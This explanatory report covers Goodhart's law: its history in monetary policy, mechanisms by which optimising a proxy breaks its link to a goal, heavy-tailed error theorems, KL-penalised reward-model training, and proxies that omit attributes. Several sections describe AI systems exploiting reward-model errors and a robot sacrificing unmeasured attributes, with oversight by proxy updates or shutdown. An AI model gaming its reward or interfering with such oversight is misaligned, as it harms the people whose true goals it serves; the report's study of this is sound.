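# Choosing a Proxy Objective That Holds Up Under Optimisation (Goodhart's Law)

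## What is a proxy objective, and why does optimising one go wrong?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimise in place of one they care about but cannot easily measure. For example, a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics. Observing understanding takes time and effort, so the school tracks scores on a standard test and tries to raise them. In this report, G stands for the true objective (here, understanding) and M for the proxy (the test score). Goodhart's law is the observation that the link between M and G tends to weaken once someone starts optimising M.

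Schools are the standard example. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), which reviews this pattern in fields from economics to ecology, opens with teachers who teach to the test until scores no longer reflect the quality of education. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also lists step counts as a proxy for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research.

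The proxy error is the difference M − G, with both on the same scale. For a test score, it includes the effects of lucky guesses, nerves and coaching. Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects or changes options to raise M. A head teacher who tries three textbooks and adopts the one with the best scores applies a little pressure, and one who tries three hundred applies more. Tying salaries to scores applies a different kind of pressure, because teachers will then change what they do.

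M can be unsafe to optimise even when it correlates highly with G. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, a correlation describes a particular reference population, such as last year's pupils under last year's teaching. Optimising means finding the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected M. That policy may not have the highest expected G, because it may lead to lessons unlike any in the reference population.

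People use the name Goodhart's law for two outcomes, one more serious than the other. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the proxy M and the goal G collapse. In such a case G may still be rising, but by less than one would expect from M. Neth uses the term proxy failure for the more serious outcome, in which optimising M eventually lowers G. Overoptimisation is the range of optimisation pressure in which M still rises while G falls.

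### From monetary policy to a proverb

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. His *Whither Now?* (1997) describes how the Bank asked him, around 1970, to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. His equations, which related money holdings to incomes and interest rates, looked quite stable, both for narrow money and for a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure as its main gauge. It also used the result to argue for lifting direct limits on bank lending, since a stable equation meant that interest rates alone could control the money supply.

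Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than its equation predicted, although the equation for narrow money held. Goodhart saw similar equations fail in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its indicator. Critics blamed lax policy for the British case. Goodhart attributed much of it to the change of regime, which had freed banks to compete for deposits with much higher interest rates and, in his view, had altered the behaviour behind the statistics.

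Goodhart wrote up the observation in what he later called a jocular footnote, for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that a regularity economists have found in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a similar observation slightly before Goodhart. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two discoveries as independent. Campbell made a broader claim than Goodhart, that the more heavily decisions rest on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, private contractors in Texarkana taught children who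 had fallen behind and earned fees based on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and defended this by saying that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal.

Most people quote the version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, gives the page number for the quotation. Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's but cruder, because it describes the failure as all or nothing, whereas Goodhart wrote of pressure, which comes in degrees.

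### Two gauges of pressure

The simplest way to measure optimisation pressure is to count the candidates the optimiser chooses from. In best-of-n, an optimiser draws n candidates from a base policy (whatever produced the options before any optimisation) and keeps the one with the highest M. The head teacher choosing among three textbooks is running best-of-3. Similarly, a language model can generate sixteen replies to a question, and the reply kept is the one that scores highest on a reward model, a scoring function learned from people's preferences.

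KL divergence measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of outcomes. For each option drawn from the optimised distribution, we divide its probability there by its probability under the base policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this value over many draws, measured in nats, and it is zero when the distribution hasn't changed. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that keeps sampling until an option falls in a set that the base policy hits with probability p, for which the divergence is −log p. Restricting choices to the top sixteenth therefore gives a divergence of log 16, or 2.77 nats.

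Best-of-16 is a little gentler, because the winner of sixteen draws does not always come from the top sixteenth. The standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If we rank the base policy's options by M and let u be the fraction that score below a given option, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw from the base policy. For the highest-scoring of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is log n + (n − 1) log u, averaged over this density. Since log u averages −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which for n = 16 is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats.

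The formula doesn't depend on M, so it is useful for comparing proxies. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) relies on this to put different reward models under the same pressure at a given n. However, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, not exact as was commonly assumed. The bound is close when every output is so improbable that n draws rarely contain the same one twice. With only two equally likely outputs, the bound is very loose, because the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats) while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

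The growth is slow for all but very small n. With models of the GPT-3 generation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats by reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself towards higher scores, before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats. At small budgets, though, best-of-n uses each nat more efficiently than reinforcement learning does.

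*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out that best-of-n is restrained because it can only return what the base policy could already produce. If a trick that inflates M turns up in one output in a thousand, it has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 draws and a 63% chance among 1,000.

### Four mechanisms

In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed four ways in which optimising M breaks its link with G. His later paper with Manheim presented simple models of them.

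The regressional mechanism comes from noise. Suppose M = G + ε, where ε is a random error. Selecting for high M then selects for both high G and high ε. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a candidate's expected G is only half as far above average as its M. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the chosen squad will disappoint anyone who expects their ability to be as exceptional as their height. A forecaster who allows for the noise can predict this gap but can't remove it, since every inexact measure has some error. In this simple model, the candidate with the highest M still has the highest expected G. Whether that is true in other models depends on how common extreme errors are.

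In the extremal mechanism, the relationship between M and G changes at high values of M. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + b when M is at most a threshold a, and G = M + c above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit, so measured speed predicts storm damage well in ordinary weather but badly in the storms that matter most. The same problem can occur with an accurate gauge if someone fits a straight line to data that curve only slightly in the observed range, then selects options far outside that range.

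The causal mechanism appears when M and G are correlated but M does not cause G. Suppose both depend on a shared cause X, so that M = X + noise and G = X + noise. Changing M directly then leaves G unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Similarly, a teacher who alters grades does not improve learning. Even a builder with a good model of local wind speeds can put up so many windmills that they slow the wind and invalidate the model.

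In the adversarial mechanism, another agent with a different goal controls X in the model M = G + X and uses it to raise M. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the supposed history of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to start farming cobras. The University of Bonn (2023) describes a better documented case in Hanoi, where the French administration paid a reward for every rat's tail. Tailless rats were soon running about the city, presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

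How a proxy can fail depends on whether the optimiser intervenes or only selects among options that already exist. Pure selection is subject to noise and changes at the extremes, but not to the causal mechanism, because choosing the applicant with the best existing score leaves the relation between score and ability as it was, while coaching applicants may alter it. Adversaries are a problem for pure selection whenever the options can anticipate the rule, as job applicants, unlike printed textbooks, can do before the selection begins. Demski and Garrabrant add that a rich enough search space will contain some candidates that behave like adversaries, even if nobody put them there.

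The same authors suggest that problems appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. This order is plausible for an optimiser searching alone, but it is a poor guide when people are being measured, because the Hanoi rewards led to rat farms without a powerful optimiser.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the list's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that its regressional category does not resemble Goodhart's original law. The second objection is historically fair, since by Goodhart's account his equation failed because banks changed their behaviour, not because he had measured money with noise. But noise affects every proxy, including those that nobody games, so anyone choosing between proxies has to account for it.

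### A worked example on a disk

Noise alone does not easily explain why optimisation does harm. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, notes that with ordinary random error, optimising M more still improves G on average under a wide range of assumptions. A reader's comment below the essay gives a neater model in which optimisation does harm without noise or an adversary.

Each option is a point (x, y) in the disk x² + y² ≤ 2, where the limit represents a fixed budget. The goal is G = x + y, but y is hard to measure, so the proxy is M = x. The optimiser starts at (0.5, 1.2) and keeps raising x, leaving y unchanged for as long as the budget permits.

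| Stage | Point | M = x | G = x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 1.2) | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| Edge of the disk | (0.748, 1.2) | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| Best point | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| G back at its starting value | (1.38, 0.32) | 1.38 | 1.70 |
| Highest possible M | (√2, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Inside the disk, each unit of x adds a full unit to G. At the edge, increasing x reduces y, at a rate of x/y units of y per unit of x. That rate is below one until the path reaches (1, 1), where the loss from y equals the gain from x. By (1.38, 0.32), the rate is above four. As a result, G stays above its starting value until M is within about 3% of its maximum, then drops quickly to 1.41.

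Anyone who tested the proxy only inside the disk would have found it perfect. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the model needs both the interior, which gives people a reason to choose x as a proxy, and the edge, where x fails. The disk is an example of the extremal mechanism, with the boundary in place of Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold. It is also a small example of a proxy that omits part of the goal.

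The starting point matters as much as the shape. Maximising x from (0, 0) also ends at G = 1.41, which is a large gain. Neth works through a similar example with a different budget constraint, where maximising one of two features lowers G from 6 to about 4.25 from one start and raises it from 4 to about 4.25 from another. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that real organisations tend to resemble the case where G falls, because people have usually already made the improvements that involve no trade-off, so any further gain on one measure makes another worse. This is an argument from plausibility, but it fits a factory or a school better than a search from scratch.

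A second proxy could measure x + y with a modest random error. Over the first stretch, from 0.5 to 0.75, it looks worse than x, which tracks every gain in G exactly. But optimising it to the limit ends nearer the best point than optimising x does. Which proxy is better therefore depends on how far someone intends to optimise it.

Anyone working with a proxy therefore faces three choices. The first is which proxy to use, considering how it will steer decisions as well as how it has correlated with the goal in the past. The second is how hard to optimise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a proxy which leads to catastrophe when a sufficiently capable agent maximises it can still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. The third is what to do when the people or systems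 being measured react, since a proxy tested on those who did not know about it may fail once they do.

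## When does selecting harder on a noisy measure stop helping?

In the regressional mechanism, the measure M is an option's true value G plus an error ε. Harder selection on M can stop raising G if very large errors are common enough, even when nobody games the score and the error is independent of G.

### Normally distributed error

Let G and ε both be normal with mean zero and variances σG² and σε². To find the average G among options that score m, set k = σG²/(σG² + σε²) and consider the quantity G − kM. Its covariance with M is σG² − k(σG² + σε²), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so learning that M = m leaves the average of G − kM at zero. It follows that

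E[G | M = m] = km = m·σG²/(σG² + σε²).

The score overstates the gain, but G still rises linearly with the score. With equal variances, moving from a score of 4 to 6 raises G by one unit. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, call a proxy like this inefficient but not doomed.

In best-of-n, the winner's expected G is ρσG times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. That maximum is about 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.9 for n = 10,000, and it keeps growing with n, but more and more slowly. So when the error is normal, the proxy with the higher correlation is better at every n.

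Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimiser's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. If the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best alternative is picked 73% of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the original paper, which had put the expected disappointment at 0.22.

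In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an error in the forecast and that the choice itself may still be good. He compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before comparing them, which in the normal case means multiplying it by k. If all the errors have the same variance, this corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. Shrinking can change which option is chosen when some are harder to measure than others. Suppose G has variance 1. An option that scores 3 with error variance 4 has an expected G of 0.6, so it is a worse choice than one that scores 2 with error variance 1, which has an expected G of 1.0.

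### Heavy-tailed error

Extreme errors are very rare when errors follow a normal distribution. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law or log-normal distribution, where the probability of an error exceeding x eventually becomes larger than e^(−ax) for any positive a, however small.

A good option with G = 2 needs an error of at least t − 2 to reach a threshold t, while an average option with G = 0 needs an error of at least t. If the error is standard normal, the good option is about 80 million times as likely to reach a threshold of 10, and its advantage grows as the threshold rises. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x above 1, its advantage almost disappears as the threshold rises. The good option is then about twice as likely to reach a threshold of 10, 6% more likely to reach 100, and 0.6% more likely to reach 1,000.

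Thomas and Kwa turned this into two theorems. For heavy tails, they assume that the error is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that when the sum of two independent errors is large, the cause is almost always one very large error. They also assume that the tail of G is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Then E[G | M ≥ t] tends to E[G] as t grows. In the limit, the selected options are no better on average than options picked at random, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

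The proof must cover two kinds of option. For options with ordinary values of G, the head start fades as in the example above, so a high threshold leaves their relative frequencies almost unchanged. An option might also pass because its G is close to t. These options add roughly t times their share to the average, so their contribution vanishes only if their share shrinks faster than 1/t. This is why the two tails must differ by more than a factor of t.

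The light-tail condition is that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, tends to zero as t rises. If G has no upper limit, E[G | M ≥ t] then grows without limit. For any level c, an option with G below c needs an error of at least t − c to be selected, while an option with G above c + 1 can be selected with an error one unit smaller. As t rises, the larger error becomes far rarer than the smaller one, so the share of selected options with G below c tends to zero. The average therefore ends up at c or higher, for every c.

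In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine how M and G correlate among the top-scoring options in the same model. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, so that increasing M further is useless, and strong when it turns negative, so that increasing M further does harm.

Exponential error is the borderline case. If an exponential error is known to exceed some value, the expected excess is the same whatever that value is. Suppose G is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error averages 0.1. Once the selection threshold passes 1, the selected options have an average G of 0.90, and raising the threshold further does not change that average.

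Power-law error produces the strong form. If its density falls as x^(−β), an option with true value g that passes a high threshold m has an expected score of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

This expression gets smaller as g gets larger. A worse option needs a bigger error to pass, and the bigger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to poor options. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot for β = 3.5, average G rises at first, then drops sharply and settles at the average of unselected options.

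As long as the error is independent of G, selecting on M never leaves the average G below its starting value, because passing a threshold always favours higher G at least slightly. Overoptimisation in this model loses gains that weaker selection would have kept.

### A near-perfect proxy against a noisy one

Correlation can therefore mislead anyone choosing between two proxies. Let G be standard normal. Proxy A equals G, except that one option in 10,000, chosen at random, gets a false bonus of 10. Its correlation with G is about 0.995. Proxy B equals G plus standard normal noise on every option, which gives a correlation of 0.71. The table shows the expected G of the option that best-of-n selects.

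| n | Chance of a false bonus in the pool | Expected G with A | Expected G with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 1.5 | 3.1 |

A is clearly better with up to a thousand candidates, but B overtakes it at about 3,600. Once the pool includes a candidate with a false bonus, A almost always picks it, and its G is that of a random candidate. At n = 100,000, around ten candidates have the bonus, and A picks the best of those ten.

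An analyst who checked both proxies on 1,000 random options would probably choose A. The sample has a 90% chance of containing no false bonus, in which case A would look perfect. Correlation depends only on variances and covariances, and the rare errors that ruin A add only about 1% to the variance of its scores, so they barely lower its correlation. When an optimiser selects only from the top of the ranking, error in the tail can matter more than overall correlation.

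The comparison also shows that the tail theorems, which describe behaviour in the limit, cannot rule out a long stretch of overoptimisation at budgets people actually use. A's error never exceeds 10, so it is as light-tailed as an error can be, and by the theorem for light tails G eventually grows without limit. At a million candidates, A picks the best of about a hundred options with the bonus, and expected G is back to 2.5. But A doesn't catch up with B again until between a hundred million and a billion candidates.

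For finite budgets with power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb against selecting a fraction smaller than about √(ρ⁻² − 1). Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation ρ of 0.99995. The threshold is best read as an order of magnitude for that type of error. Under this rule, a user of A would stop at the top 10%, although A does well up to one in a thousand. In another of their cases, where G also follows a power law, harm begins only at a selection of roughly one in four million.

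*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an even smaller example, in which G ends up below its starting point. A generator produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. M and G have a correlation of about 0.88 across the generator's ordinary output. But the rare third output is the worst and has the highest proxy score, so a strong enough optimiser always returns it. True acceptability is then 0.4, compared with an average of 0.74 for a random draw. Proxy A cannot cause such a drop because its false bonuses fall on good and bad options alike, whereas the error here favours the worst output most.

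### When the error depends on the goal

The main objection to the tail theorems is that real errors often depend on G. Thomas and Kwa raise this objection themselves, using the example of a human who rates research plans. Ambitious plans have more varied consequences and are harder to judge, so large errors and extreme values of G are likely to occur together. In a follow-up, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), they describe the assumption of independence as probably the weakest part of the earlier work.

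Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They first let G and the error be jointly normal with covariance c. If G has the larger variance, then at high thresholds

E[G | M > m] ≈ m·(σG² + c)/(σG² + σε² + 2c),

so G still grows without limit. At the same time, the correlation between M and G among the selected options falls to zero. They call this combination benign. Proxy B is an example: its correlation with G is 0.71 overall, 0.30 among the top 1% of scores and 0.22 among the top 0.01%, yet its expected G keeps rising. A fading correlation among the best scorers is therefore weak evidence of harm, since it arises partly because the selected options all have similar scores.

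The variance condition guarantees that σG² + c is positive. Without it, the slope can be negative, for example when σG² = 1, σε² = 4 and c = −1.5. In that case M is negatively correlated with G across all options, which an ordinary test would detect. When M and G are jointly normal and positively correlated before selection, selecting harder on M keeps raising the expected value of G.

Selection does much more harm in their heavy-tailed example, where G is exponential with mean 1 and the error follows a power law built so that the largest errors fall on options with the smallest G. As the threshold rises, average G tends to zero, its lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the strong form. Surprisingly, G falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a small G. In an earlier example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, G has no lower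 bound and its average goes to minus infinity. The error in that example has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but its thicker tail at lower values of G is enough to cause the fall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when both tails are light. Their proof covers only jointly normal variables, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample showing that the conclusion fails more generally. In the counterexample, G is standard normal. Options with G between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and M measures all the others perfectly. At a high threshold, the selected group is mostly mediocre options with lucky errors, because these are far more common than excellent options. As the threshold rises, the group's average G approaches 1, because the mediocre options that pass tend to be those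 at the upper edge of the noisy range. The paper gives this limit as 0. With either limit, selecting harder eventually stops helping. If every option had the noisy error, average G would keep growing. Measuring the best options more accurately made selection worse because it removed the lucky errors that would have raised some of their scores above the threshold.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these results that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Proxy A illustrates how hard it is to locate. The claim about the default has less support, because the theorems show which errors lead to which outcome but not how common each kind of error is.

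### Why a KL penalty does not rescue heavy-tailed error

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The training objective is E[M] − β·KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope that a policy close to the base will stay where M is accurate.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this protection can fail completely. If M is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target for average M and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Such a policy can be built by picking a high score t and raising the probability that M exceeds it to c/t, for a constant c. This raises average M by about c or more. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t)·log[(c/t)/P], where P is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so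 the divergence tends to zero as t rises.

With the earlier 1/x³ tail and c = 10, the policy at t = 1,000 raises the chance of an extreme score from one in a billion to one in a hundred, for a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it raises the chance from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Average M goes up by about 15 in both cases. With a normal tail, the KL divergence would instead grow roughly in proportion to t.

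If G is light-tailed, a policy so close to the base can barely change average G, so almost all of the increase in M is error. This result does not require independence, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely let both M and the KL divergence grow, in which case G might still improve. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed value, because a policy that has reached that value can raise M most easily by making its rare errors more extreme.

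A different penalty can close this loophole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. For the two policies above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme policy now receives the larger penalty. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far M can rise. They also show that best-of-n is less exposed than KL-penalised training, because its expected top score grows only as a power of log n. Both guarantees limit the inflation of M, but neither ensures that G improves.

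Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails are in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Since nobody can observe G directly, they looked at the scores themselves, arguing that errors are rarely heavy-tailed when the scores are light-tailed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base policy, Starling's scores also looked roughly normal.

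Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable under the base policy. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search therefore didn't find the exploit described in the theorem, where a small divergence yields a large gain, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

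If the error is independent and light-tailed, G should keep rising, but in OpenAI's experiments with reward models it eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent, since outputs that a reward model overrates may tend to have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

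Tails may also differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated them separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. Their scale is not comparable with the one above, because their scores have a fixed maximum and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to it. Still, the variation suggests that pooling scores across prompts, as Kwa and colleagues did, can hide the prompts on which hard selection is most dangerous.

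## What happens when the proxy leaves out part of the goal?

Errors in a proxy can be systematic. Often M measures only part of what people want, as when a hospital tracks waiting times but not the quality of treatment. The disk example, with G = x + y and M = x, showed that such a proxy can work well at first and then do harm. The amount of harm depends on which decisions people make with M and on whether the measured and unmeasured parts of G compete for the same resources.

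### The nail factory

*Constructing Goodhart* discusses an old story in which planners judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. Here G is the economic value of the nails, which in a simplified account depends on their number, size and strength. Every choice the managers make affects value through at least one of these.

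Suppose the managers use the number of nails to decide how many machines to install. More machines make more nails without changing their size or strength, so the count ranks the options correctly. But the count is not a sound proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but each is smaller, and the count doesn't measure size.

More generally, we can draw arrows from the choices, through the intermediate factors, to the goal G. The proxy M is a bottleneck if every path from the choices to G runs through it. In that case, optimising M cannot damage G through a path that bypasses M. If other factors affect G without passing through M, an optimiser will reduce them by any amount that raises M even slightly.

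To choose a proxy, a designer can check whether any variable the optimiser controls affects the goal G in a way that the proxy M doesn't capture. If none does, and more M always means more G, then M is safe to optimise using those variables. If one does, the designer can either add the missing factor to M or prevent the optimiser from changing that variable.

Shared resources make the test harder to apply than it looks. A new machine needs workers, and if they come from quality inspection, the number of machines affects strength after all. Any tight budget creates hidden effects like this, so a lever that passed the test in a factory with spare capacity may fail it in one at full capacity.

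### When the easy gains run out

A proxy that leaves out part of the goal does not always do harm immediately. If the current mould makes giant, useless nails, a smaller one improves both number and size. But *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most organisations have already made the improvements that involve no trade-off. The remaining choices do involve trade-offs, such as number against size, and the sales and quality departments argue over them until they reach a compromise, which is probably not the best one. If that compromise favoured quality too heavily, making more nails may raise G for a while, but G falls once the number goes past the best compromise.

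*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) uses gradients to locate this turning point for an optimiser that adjusts many settings in small steps. The gradient of M is the direction in which M rises fastest. Following it also raises G as long as the gradients of M and G are less than 90 degrees apart, or somewhat closer if the steps are large. The essay's example is a small neural network trained on ten noisy data points, where M is the fit to those points and G is the fit to new data. G improved for the first ten passes through the training data and then got worse, while M kept improving. The angle between the gradients passed 90 degrees at about the time G began to get worse. Using this angle as a warning sign requires at least a small sample of G, which in this example came from the new data.

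### How far can the true objective fall?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that optimises a proxy, M, covering only some of them. The person's goal, G, rises with every attribute, but a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot keeps changing the world only to raise M.

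The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal G is the sum of these attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers set the proxy M to revenue plus engagement quality.

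Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2, and diversity and well-being each start at 6, so G is 16. The system can raise revenue and engagement first by using spare capacity, and then by shifting resources from diversity and well-being. G peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. M is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which leaves G at 14.1.

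In this example the loss stops once diversity reaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their theorem on unlimited losses covers the example, but the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. Here, resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources and would not help a system maximise M.

A simpler case shows how G can fall without limit. Let x + y be at most 2, let M = x, and let

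G = −e^(−x) − e^(−y).

Each extra unit of x or y adds less value than the one before, and value falls faster and faster as either runs short. The optimiser starts at (0, 1), raises x until it reaches the limit, and then takes resources from y.

| Point (x, y) | M | G |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1.37 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −0.74 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | −1.14 |
| (3, −1) | 3 | −2.77 |
| (5, −3) | 5 | −20.1 |
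| (7, −5) | 7 | −148 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that two conditions together guarantee this kind of collapse. First, for any level u, the possible states with G at or above u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually takes G below u, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot searches.

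The proof starts from the state with the highest M among those where G is at least u. This state exists because the set is closed and bounded. From there, the robot can lower an attribute that M omits and use the freed resources to raise one that M counts. M is then higher than in any state where G is at least u. A robot that keeps approaching the maximum of M must therefore pass into states where G is below u.

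Both conditions matter. If G were simply x + y, moving units from y to x would leave G at 2, however far the optimiser went. If y could not fall below zero, the optimiser would stop at (2, 0), where G is still higher than at the start. People deciding what to leave out of a proxy should therefore ask how low each omitted attribute could go, as well as how much it matters now.

The paper also gives a sufficient test for the condition on states. It defines an attribute's sensitivity as the extra G per unit of resources used when the attribute increases slightly. The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, each unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and both G and total resource use are sums of separate contributions from each attribute. Diminishing returns are common, so the result is relevant well beyond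 robots, although attributes that can fall indefinitely are rarer.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The simpler one forbids the robot to change any attribute that M omits. M and G then differ only by a constant in every state the robot can reach. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being stay at 6, revenue and engagement rise to about 3.7, and G reaches 19.5. However, designers must protect attributes they may never have listed. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

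The other remedy lets the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either issue a new proxy or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between checks the robot could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in M. In the worst case, the person's best choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

The guarantee holds only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only to put the freed resources into M. The person should then build each proxy from the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. Close to the current state, any efficient increase in M also raises G, because resources move from where they do less good to where they do more. In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so the proxy should contain the attributes with the lowest values, which at the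 start are revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and G is at its maximum of 20, so the person should stop the robot.

The robot must also move slowly enough for the person to react and must not interfere with the updates. If G is concave and the resource constraint is convex, the robot eventually reaches the best possible state when its proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes and it is not allowed to change the others.

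This remedy is hard to apply. To choose the next proxy, the designers have to know how scarce community well-being has become, but they left it out of M because they could hardly measure it. Updating is most realistic when people can measure an attribute occasionally but not continuously. A later section covers how well updated proxies work in practice.

### Including everything is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that the philosopher Sven Neth found this model insightful but thought it covered too narrow a range of proxies. A proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than G. Cross and colleagues therefore studied proxies that include every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates.

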